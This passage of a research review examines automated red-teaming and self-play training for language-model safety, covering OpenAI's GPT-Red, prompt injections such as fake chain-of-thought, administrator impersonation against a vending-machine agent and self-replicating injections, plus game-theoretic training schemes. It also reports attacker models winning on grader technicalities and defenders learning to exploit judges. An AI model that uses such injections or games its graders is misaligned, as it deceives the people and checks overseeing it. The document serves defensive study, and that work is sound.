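An attacker rewarded only for success could earn rewards by cheating, for example by rewriting the output of a tool that no outsider could alter, or by putting new orders for the defender in a file that the user controls. Wallace and colleagues prevent this by fixing in advance which part of the scenario GPT-Red may edit, excluding trusted material such as the user's instruction files. Programs and language models then reject any attack that breaks the rules.

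Jailbreaks need two more filters. One rejects any prompt that already contains the forbidden material and only asks the defender to translate or reword it, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

Wallace and colleagues reviewed the checks by hand and judged them highly effective, but they don't give an error rate, and some of their examples show attackers winning on technicalities. In one, the defender's instructions prohibited emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted Chinese text as a violation, so the attacker won if the defender complied. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. Another attacker asked for a data structure nested at least 50 levels deep, because language models tend to lose count of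 the brackets.

A more capable attacker will presumably get better at finding these loopholes as well as real weaknesses. Some of its successes in a large training run may therefore have little to do with security, and a defender that trains on them partly learns the grader's quirks.

### Does the attacker need to train?

A skilled attacker that never changes might be enough, especially if it can test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues checked this in smaller self-play experiments on IH-Challenge. The attacker was a "helpful-only" model (one that OpenAI hadn't trained to refuse harmful requests), and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models.

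The experiment compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks without testing them, a frozen model with the query tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. On direct injections held out of training, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

This comparison is more useful than the one for Self-RedTeam, where the defender-only version trained on a fixed set of prompts, because here even the weaker attackers could write new ones. It still doesn't isolate the value of a defender that keeps changing, because neither of the frozen attackers had learned to attack. That would require training an attacker first, freezing it, and then training a defender against it. Wallace and colleagues tried training an attacker alone and report that it did well mainly against the defender it had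 practised on and was more prone to mode collapse, but they don't show those results.

During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new strategy, then fell as the defender learned to resist it. Crude attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early, while more elaborate attacks emerged only late in training. This supports the case for scale fairly directly, since a shorter run would have ended before the defender faced the elaborate ones.

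The rise and fall could also have been the circling that Wang and colleagues saw in Safety Self-Play, with each player forgetting old lessons as it learned new ones. To check, Wallace and colleagues pitted saved versions of the attacker and defender from different points in the run against each other. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones, including against old defenders, so the attacker was accumulating skill, at least on this set of tasks.

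In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, as DeepMind's attacker had in 2022. Adding more defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, pushed it to look for each one's particular weakness. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it found against each one on the other eight, many failed.

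They take this as a sign of varied strategies. It's reasonable evidence that the attacker tailored its attacks, but two attacks can use the same strategy and still differ in a detail that matters to only one defender. Counting the strategies, as Liu and colleagues did for Self-RedTeam, would have given more direct evidence of variety.

Search and self-play are each supported by a controlled experiment, but no published experiment isolates the effect of varying the scenarios. The claim that varied environments widen the attacker's range rests mostly on how well the finished GPT-Red performs in unfamiliar settings.

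### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

To compare its models with human attackers, OpenAI reused scenarios from a 2025 contest in indirect prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a replacement, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't query the defender, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did best. In its post on the project, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

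Much of that gap is due to search, since GPT-5.5 also did much better than the humans once it could test its drafts. The contest also supplied the scenarios and the goals. Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

A smaller test gives a better idea of what training added. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each had to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Both had the same tools, could choose which scenario to attempt next, and could carry lessons between them. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. With only three runs for each attacker on these ten scenarios, the result is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if training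 had extended the range of scenarios the attacker could solve.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. Vendy took requests over Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

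GPT-Red managed all three on the live machine, using fabricated details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Impersonating someone in authority is an old trick, but GPT-Red found a version that worked in simulation and still worked on the real agent. It was helped by a simulation that OpenAI says closely matched the real system. A stranger attacking Vendy would be unlikely to have such a close simulation.

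GPT-Red's best-known discovery is the fake chain-of-thought attack, in which planted text imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender accepts the attacker's conclusions as its own. A separate team told MIT Technology Review that it had developed a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version before the other team published theirs, and has updated its paper to acknowledge their work. Whoever came first, GPT-Red found a serious weakness without copying it from people, but because people found it too, this case doesn't show that GPT-Red can find attacks that human experts would miss.

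### How OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6

GPT-Red trained through self-play against defenders that predated GPT-5.6, up to and including GPT-5.5. After that training ended, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections and added them to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside ordinary tasks and other safety training. GPT-5.6 was never a player in the self-play game, so GPT-Red didn't learn from its defences.

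OpenAI explains in its post that it keeps GPT-Red separate so that its malicious skills stay out of the models the public can use. But this means the theoretical case for self-play, which requires an attacker that can't improve any further against the defender, no longer applies directly to the released model. OpenAI doesn't describe retraining GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6.

OpenAI also trained earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the company's post. Either way, the recent models that serve as a baseline for GPT-5.6 had already received some of this training.

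### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI's main results are as follows.

| Test | Where the attacks came from | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% throughout, and up to 89% |
| Repeat of the contest scenarios | GPT-Red, testing drafts on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original contest attacks | People attacking earlier models | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
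| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | An OpenAI attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row covers three ways of keeping material out of training. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each broad area, such as web search. Finally, they left coding agents out of GPT-5.6's robustness training altogether, although GPT-Red had practised on coding tasks.

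These tests are demanding, and a model that had merely memorised its training attacks would have done badly on them. Still, many attacks succeeded. At the lower end of the range, close to half may have worked, although Wallace and colleagues note that labelling and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. MIT Technology Review reports comparable results from OpenAI for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% of which worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6.

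In the second test, GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the contest's scenarios, and its success rate fell with every release. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its draft attacks, so the result is more impressive than if GPT-5.6 had only resisted a replay of old attacks. Real attackers would also have to get past safeguards outside the model, which OpenAI switched off for the test. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which gave it an advantage over an attacker that had never trained against it. A fairer test would use an equally skilled attacker with different habits, or a GPT-Red retrained against GPT-5.6.

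The rate of under 4% is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared with GPT-Red's 84% success on GPT-5.1, which counts scenarios. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the remaining rate for the stronger injections at about 3.8% and notes that a sizable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. The risk depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios. If every attempt has a 3.8% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. If GPT-5.6 always fails in a few scenarios and never in the rest, repeated attempts add little, and OpenAI would know which scenarios to fix.

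GPT-5.6 got a perfect score on attacks that people wrote without GPT-Red. The contestants had written these attacks to beat models available in 2025, and OpenAI replayed them against GPT-5.6, so no contestant could try something else after an attack failed. The result shows that GPT-5.6 resists attacks people had already found, but not how long the same people would need to find a new one that works.

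The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is the most dramatic result, but also the one where training and test were most alike. The test attacks came from an earlier OpenAI attacker that specialised in fake chains of thought, and GPT-Red produced attacks of this kind too. In an appendix, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the model-written attacks in their direct-injection tests are closer to what the training procedure produces. The comparison model, GPT-5.1, had substantial robustness training but hadn't trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The result is therefore good evidence that training can nearly remove a weakness once an attacker has found it, but it provides little evidence about weaknesses the attacker hasn't found.

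One of the direct-injection tests, TensorTrust, came from outside the company. It is a collection of attacks from an online game in which players try to get past a password instruction. GPT-5.6 did better on it than GPT-5.1, but these attacks are also replayed.

OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, and a model that reasons better may be better at noticing suspicious text anyway. The large gain on fake chains of thought is hard to explain without the targeted training, but general progress could account for part of the steadier improvement on the contest scenarios.

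The gains don't seem to come from refusing more. In its post, OpenAI says the model's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that the company ran dedicated tests for overrefusal. In several of the published examples, GPT-5.6 notes in its reasoning that a search result or file contains an injection, then continues with the user's task.

### Can the flywheel keep turning?

According to the same post, GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections by the time of release. That low rate is excellent for the defender but makes the attacker harder to improve, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets very little reward to learn from. Ge and colleagues stopped training MART when about 10% of new attacks still worked, a rate about 200 times higher.

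Wallace and colleagues instead expect more robust models to provide a better learning signal. They have some grounds for this. GPT-Red can use the defender's token probabilities to tell which failed attacks came close to succeeding, and each new attacker can start from a more capable model. Indirect injections also still succeed often enough to learn from. But the evidence so far covers only one completed turn of the flywheel at full scale, plus the smaller precursors. The test will be whether an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 finds new weaknesses, and whether those take more computing power to find than the last ones did.

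Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. MIT Technology Review reports that it is still not very good at using images. OpenAI plans to try to fill these gaps with more of the same training.

OpenAI has also relied on other methods for jailbreaks. In its system card for GPT-5.6, it says it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. Human experts and outside testers also looked for gaps.

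People can also extend GPT-Red's range. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that one approach is to give it an attack that a person invented and have it look for all the variations. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, thought the self-play results looked very promising, but said it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. Having people invent attacks and GPT-Red vary them seems sensible, since GPT-Red is extremely persistent once it has an attack to work on, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that some ideas may have to come from elsewhere.

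*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes injections that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. They make an agent carry out a harmful task and also copy the injection into its own emails or files, where another agent might read it. OpenAI found the first in June, compared them to a computer worm, and saw no effects outside simulations. Each published case shows one agent copying the injection, so none shows it spreading through a chain of agents.

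*AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, gives more detail on how OpenAI found them. According to the article, the attacker had an extra goal besides the usual kinds, which was to make the defender repeat the injection where others could see it. An attacker trained in the style of GPT-Red, based on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, then found the email and file versions. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, produced a more complicated version that led an agent through a series of Slack messages.

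The attackers worked out how to make an injection spread, but they had been instructed to look for one that did. A larger training run with the old list of goals would not have rewarded self-replication as such, and might never have produced these attacks often enough for a defender to learn from them. OpenAI has now added self-replication to GPT-Red's training goals, and therefore expects future models to resist this kind of attack better.

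## The case for separate players, mixed goals and many opponents

OpenAI kept GPT-Red separate from the models it attacked and gave it several to practise on. Several research teams think these choices matter regardless of scale. They want to keep the training game but object to Self-RedTeam's version, in which a single model plays both sides for almost exactly opposite rewards. They think this can produce a defender that is safe only because it refuses everything, and that a model that learns both roles at once may become a weak attacker.

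### Safe but useless equilibria

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show that two very different defenders can be at equilibrium in the idealised game behind Theorem 1, where a refusal always scores 0. One refuses everything, while the other, which they call an oracle, stays safe on malicious prompts and gives the most helpful safe reply to all others.

As before, the refusing defender is at equilibrium only if the attacker sends nothing but prompts on which no reply beats a refusal:

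$$\max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D) = 0$$

Here $V$ is the defender's average score. An attacker facing the oracle would settle on such prompts anyway, because any other prompt lets the oracle score points.

In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the players the same average scores, so the refuser and the oracle both score 0. They differ only on harmless prompts, which the attacker doesn't send, so the rewards don't favour the oracle for being useful.

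Self-RedTeam includes harmless seed prompts, so a defender that can tell them from harmful ones could do better by answering them than by refusing everything. Under that condition, refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium strategy.

The results suggest that this works. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Liu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.4% of them before training and 94.8% after, although it answered fewer harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. La Malfa and colleagues found small drops of 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points on XSTest for three Qwen models. Theorem 1 does not guarantee a usable model, because always refusing is an equilibrium, but harmless prompts seem to keep training well away from it.

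### When one model plays both sides

La Malfa and colleagues have another objection, which harmless prompts don't answer. In Self-RedTeam, one set of parameters $\theta$ has to produce both the attack $y_A$ and the reply $y_D$. If each role learns only from the text it wrote, the two updates add up to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\right]$$

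Each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ term is the direction to move the parameters to make a piece of text more likely. When the defender resists, $r$ is positive, so the update makes the safe reply more likely and the failed attack less likely. When the attack works, $r$ is negative, so the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict in the shared parameters. The attacker then stops seriously challenging the defender, a state they call self-consistency.

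Part of this would happen with two models as well, since any attacker that learns from rewards will write fewer of the attacks that fail. To see what sharing adds, La Malfa and colleagues consider a small step of size $\eta$ that improves only the defender. If $J_A$ and $J_D$ are the average rewards of the attacker and the defender, then

$$J_A(\theta^+)\approx J_A(\theta)+\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta J_A,\nabla_\theta J_D\rangle$$

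The product in angle brackets is positive if training the two roles moves the parameters in similar directions and negative if it moves them in opposite ones. If it is negative, training the model to defend makes it a worse attacker. This could easily happen, because a model that learns to refuse requests for malware may also refuse to write a jailbreak about malware. Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker did refuse a quarter of its tasks.

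But the formula doesn't determine the sign. The derivation leaves out the different instructions the model gets for each role, and a large model may be able to keep the roles apart. So the argument shows that sharing parameters can weaken the attacker, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the original model and trains a small LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter for each role. Where the original model uses a large matrix $W$, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32 adds only about 262,000. Both roles can use the same copy of the large model, and updating one adapter leaves the other unchanged, so the attacker affects the defender only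 through the prompts it sends.

The new system kept Self-RedTeam's instructions, source of seed prompts and judge. The table gives attack success rates on three of the tests.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | Persona jailbreaks | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 94.9% | 67.7% | 24.1% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 88.5% | 60.3% | 15.6% |
| | Separate adapters | 72.1% | 32.0% | 8.8% |
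| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 89.7% | 61.3% | 23.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 72.6% | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| | Separate adapters | 75.6% | 38.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 84.5% | 64.7% | 11.9% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 66.1% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
| | Separate adapters | 70.6% | 44.6% | 9.3% |

Separate adapters do much better than Self-RedTeam on the smallest model and about as well on the middle one. On the largest, Self-RedTeam does better on five of the seven tests that use harmful requests. Larger models may be better at keeping the two roles apart, or the adapters may be too small to teach a large model much.

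The evidence is clearer that separation produces a stronger attacker. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise and sent the results to the original Qwen models, with GPT-5.4 as judge. The separately trained attackers succeeded 35% of the time on the 3B model and 24% on the 7B model, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. Some of the gap on the 3B model arose because Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote advice on improving the prompt instead of an attack. Yet on the 7B model, the stronger attacker didn't produce a clearly safer defender on the standard tests.

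The experiment also changed two things at once. The new system separates the two roles and updates only adapters, while Self-RedTeam updates the whole model. Training a single adapter for both roles would show how much of the improvement comes from separation. Small adapters limit the damage to other abilities. The 3B model's average on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam but only to 73.8% with adapters. However, some adapter runs collapsed, typically into strings of exclamation marks.

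Self-play experiments outside safety training give conflicting evidence on whether to separate the roles. *ANCORA* (2026), which applies self-play to verifiable reasoning, argues that shared parameters stop either role from drifting too far, a useful restraint that separate models lose. It also notes the opposite finding for an earlier tool-use system. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a 3B model's outputs lost variety faster when training updated both roles than when it updated only one. There probably isn't a general answer, and the table above suggests that model size is part of the reason.

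### AdvGame: goals that aren't exact opposites

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) present AdvGame, a system that uses two complete models and also changes each model's goal. Like OpenAI, they want to keep attacking skills out of the model that people will use, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe for that reason alone.

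One objection to exactly opposite rewards is that they make the attacker's task too easy. Suppose an attack confuses the defender into writing gibberish. Gibberish is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer, so the defender scores badly and a zero-sum attacker scores well. The attacker can then win without finding a way to get harmful help.

The criticism applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. Under the illustrative weights used earlier, the attacker gains three points when a harmful prompt gets a harmful reply and loses three when it gets a refusal. If WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker loses only one point for a gibberish reply. The attacker therefore has some incentive to elicit gibberish, but a much larger one to elicit a harmful reply.

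In AdvGame, the attacker $\rho$ rewrites a seed $s$ as a prompt $x$, and the defender $\pi$ gives a reply $y$. The seed's class $c$ is either harmful ($h$) or benign ($b$). The players solve separate problems:

$$\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{att}}(c,s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\rho(x\mid c,s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c,s)}\right]$$

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

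The term with $\beta$ penalises each player for moving away from its starting model, which helps keep the attacks readable. The rewards $R$ come from comparisons. A judge sees two replies and picks the one that complies better or the one that deflects better, where deflecting means giving safe information related to the request. For the defender, the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ is

$$P_{\text{def}}(y\succ y')=\begin{cases}P_{\text{deflect}}(y\succ y') & c=h\\ P_{\text{comply}}(y\succ y') & c=b\end{cases}$$

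For the attacker, Paulus and colleagues swap the two cases:

$$P_{\text{att}}\big((x,y)\succ(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}P_{\text{comply}}(y\succ y') & c=h\\ P_{\text{deflect}}(y\succ y') & c=b\end{cases}$$

The attacker therefore wins by getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, and gibberish does neither. These formulas apply when the rewritten prompts keep the meaning of the seed. A prompt that changes the meaning loses to one that keeps it, and the defender learns nothing from replying to the changed prompt.

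The comparisons imply a reward $R$ through $P(y\succ y')=\sigma(R(y)-R(y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the judge picks one reply over another 73% of the time, the first reply's reward is one point higher.

In each round, the attacker writes two versions of a seed, and the defender writes two replies to each version. The judge picks the better reply in each pair, and training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The judge then compares the two attacks using only the defender's better reply to each, so an attack doesn't get credit for one unlucky reply.

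Paulus and colleagues show that this game has exactly one equilibrium when each player can set its probabilities freely, so the useless defender can't be a second equilibrium alongside the useful one. But the penalty for moving away from the starting model leaves every reply with some probability. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply half the time, and a safe reply earns half a point more. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in their experiments, the equilibrium defender would still give the harmful reply about 0.7% of the time.

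### What accounts for AdvGame's results?

The upper rows of this table show how often attacks succeeded, and the last two show usefulness. PAIR is the adaptive attack that revises its prompts, and Arena-Hard is an automated test of answer quality.

| | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
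| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Persona jailbreaks | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Harmless prompts in jailbreak style answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Arena-Hard score | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

For Qwen, this is a large gain in safety with a small downside. Llama's results are worse. After AdvGame training, it still failed on 42% of persona jailbreaks, and it refused about 30% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, which is more than the slight loss Paulus and colleagues describe.

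The comparison on Llama may also be unfair to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had to train the Llama version themselves, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 29.9% to 13.1%. Liu and colleagues report a much smaller drop for their final Llama model, from 24.7% to 22.0%. Their version without the ordinary requests fell to 16.9% and seems closer to the one Paulus and colleagues tested.

AdvGame also had more resources. It ran on 16 graphics processors for up to 48 hours and used judges with 32 or 70 billion parameters, whereas Self-RedTeam ran on four processors for a few hours and used a judge with 7 billion. Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of their Qwen system one at a time, which gives a better idea of what mattered.

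| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Persona jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the required format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest models write the training examples | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Numerical rewards, with a different learning algorithm | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

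In the full system, a running average of recent versions of each model generates the training examples, which smooths out sudden changes. Removing the averaging hurt results more than stopping the attacker from improving. Even with an attacker that never learned to jailbreak, AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam on all three tests.

The version of AdvGame with numerical rewards is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It differs mainly on the points under dispute, because it uses separate models and gives them goals that aren't opposites. It beats Self-RedTeam clearly on WildJailbreak, 22.3% to 41.1%, but only slightly on HarmBench. Separate models and mixed goals probably help, but most of AdvGame's lead seems to come from how it judges replies and updates the models.

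### MAGIC and the best reply to every prompt

*MAGIC* uses two models as well, but keeps their rewards opposite apart from a bonus for an attacker that follows the required format. Its safety theorem uses the stricter, subgame-perfect kind of equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best reply to every prompt:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid y_A)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_D\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\left[r_D(y_A,y_D)\right]\quad\text{for every }y_A$$

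The attacker must also do as well as it can against that defender. *MAGIC* defines a reply as safe if it scores at least 0. It proves that if every prompt has some safe reply, such as a refusal, then every reply the defender might give at this equilibrium is safe.

1. Take any prompt, and let $M$ be the score of the best available reply. The fallback guarantees that $M$ is at least 0.
2. Suppose the defender sometimes gives a reply that scores less than $M$. It could raise its average by giving the best reply instead, so it wasn't playing a best response.
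3. Every reply it gives must therefore score exactly $M$, which is at least 0.

Requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out both kinds of bad equilibrium. In the earlier example with prompts A, B and C, a defender that fails on C doesn't meet this requirement, even if the attacker can't write C. A defender that refuses every request for a cake recipe doesn't meet it either, as long as a helpful reply scores higher than a refusal.

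But the proof doesn't use the attacker. Any training method that produced the best reply to every prompt would give the same guarantee, even without a game. The theorem describes the defender that developers want, but doesn't show whether playing against an attacker will produce it.

Training alternates between the attacker and the defender in blocks of 15 steps. While the attacker is frozen, it writes one attack for each seed. The defender writes four replies, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The defender is then frozen while the attacker writes four attacks for each seed. The defender therefore moves towards a best response only on prompts the attacker sends. *MAGIC* acknowledges that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models.

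*MAGIC* gives the attacker a wider range at the start by training it on 8,800 disguised requests covering 20 kinds of rewriting, along with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. During the game, the attacker learned to combine tricks, for instance by adding a translation to a role-play. It also became stronger against models it hadn't trained with, succeeding 31.3% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24.7% for an untrained attacker.

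*MAGIC*'s experiments on Qwen2.5-7B show something unexpected about what the game adds.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts in jailbreak style answered | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker without the initial training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
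| Full *MAGIC* | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full game produces the least safe defender of the four trained versions, but that defender still answers nearly all harmless requests. A skilled attacker that keeps changing therefore seems to have taught it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This is a useful benefit, though it differs from the usual argument for a training game, that a stronger attacker makes a safer defender. The balance was worse on Qwen2.5-14B, where the share of XSTest questions answered fell from 93.6% to 88.8%.

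### Populations of opponents

A defender that trains only against the latest attacker can lose its resistance to earlier ones. Suppose one attacker uses role-play and another uses translation, and two defenders resist them to different degrees. The table gives made-up attack success rates.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attacker | 10% | 50% |
| Translation attacker | 60% | 20% |

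If each side responds only to the other's last move, they keep repeating the same strategies. Defender 1 counters role-play, so the attacker switches to translation. Defender 2 counters translation, so the attacker returns to role-play, and the defender returns to Defender 1.

The double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, avoids this by keeping the old players. It repeats three steps.

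1. Test every attacker in the pool against every defender and record the results in a table.
2. Find the equilibrium of that table. Here the attackers should each play half the time, Defender 1 should play three-eighths of the time, and attacks then succeed 35% of the time.
3. Find the best new attacker against the mixture of defenders and the best new defender against the mixture of attackers, and add both to the pool.

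A new defender now has to handle both role-play and translation. If neither search finds an improvement, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game, including strategies that never entered the pool.

That guarantee depends on the "oracles", procedures that always find the best response. Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues described in 2017, follow the same three steps but use reinforcement learning to train each new player. This makes the method practical for games too large to search exhaustively. It also weakens the guarantee, because training may fail to find a better response even when one exists.

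Ma and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023 as the Red Teaming Game, in a paper later retitled *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. A population of attackers talked to a defender over several turns, and a solver searched for an equilibrium among them. To counter mode collapse, they added a measure of diversity based on the attacks' meaning. They reported that their method found varied attacks and improved the defender's safety more than existing hand-designed approaches.

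Differences in what prompts mean are an imperfect guide to how they differ as attacks, though. Ten role-play prompts on ten subjects may all exploit the same weakness. La Malfa and colleagues found that attacks from their system and from Self-RedTeam covered similar areas when mapped by meaning, even though one set worked about twice as often.

Keeping a population also takes a lot of compute. Ten attackers and ten defenders require 100 match-ups, and every round adds more. The solution is a mixture of defenders, while a company usually wants to release one model. GPT-Red's training used a part of the idea that needs less compute, giving an attacker many defenders to practise on without solving for an equilibrium.

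### When the judge is wrong

Changing the players doesn't remove the judge's mistakes, which can even change which system appears to work. Three teams tested what appears to be the same released Self-RedTeam model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, on persona jailbreaks. La Malfa and colleagues found that training had cut the attack success rate from 61.3% to 42.3%. Paulus and colleagues found that it stayed at 36.3%, and *MAGIC* reports a drop from 32.7% to 32.3%.

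Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the judges counted. Paulus and colleagues changed the standard test suite to measure whether a reply was harmful instead of whether the model refused. Self-RedTeam may have taught the model to refuse more of these prompts without reducing the number of harmful answers. Counting refusals would also explain an odd result from La Malfa and colleagues, in which a collapsed 7B model "failed" against every persona jailbreak but complied with only 3.2% of harmless questions. A string of exclamation marks would count as a failure because it isn't a refusal, even though it doesn't help an attacker.

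Two judges can produce similar attack success rates but different harmfulness scores. *MAGIC* used Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o to assess the same replies from Qwen2.5-7B. The attack success rate was 24.1% with Qwen3Guard and 25.6% with GPT-4o, but the average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 with Qwen3Guard and 0.49 with GPT-4o. A training game that used the harmfulness score as a reward would train the players differently depending on the judge.

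During training, the effect of a judge's mistake depends on the other rewards. *MAGIC* gives the defender one point for a harmless reply and half a point for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer, and it deducts the same amounts for the opposite. Refusing a harmful request earns 1.5 points. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, that answer earns 0.5, so the defender still does better to refuse. This works because *MAGIC*'s refusal reward depends on the original seed, so the attacker can't flip it by disguising the request, as it can in Self-RedTeam.

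This rule's weakness is that the rewards don't stop the attacker from turning a harmful seed into a harmless request. The attacker loses 1.5 points for a failed attack, but only 0.5 if it makes the request harmless and the defender helps. The defender would earn an extra point by refusing the harmless request, so this drift would teach it to overrefuse. AdvGame guards against this by checking whether each attack keeps its seed's meaning, so the protection depends on how accurate the check is.

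Pairwise comparison deals with a different problem. Suppose a judge is too generous by an amount $b$ to every reply to a certain prompt. The error disappears when it compares two of them:

$$\sigma\big((R(y)+b)-(R(y')+b)\big)=\sigma\big(R(y)-R(y')\big)$$

This can't be the whole explanation for AdvGame's results, because the version that scored each reply separately also compared the scores afterwards, which removes the same error. Showing the judge both replies together must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the differences easier to detect. With separate scoring, rewards looked better during training, but the finished defender was less safe. Paulus and colleagues take the weaker test results as a sign that the models had learned to exploit the judge, but they caution that the two versions' training rewards aren't directly comparable because they came from different judges.

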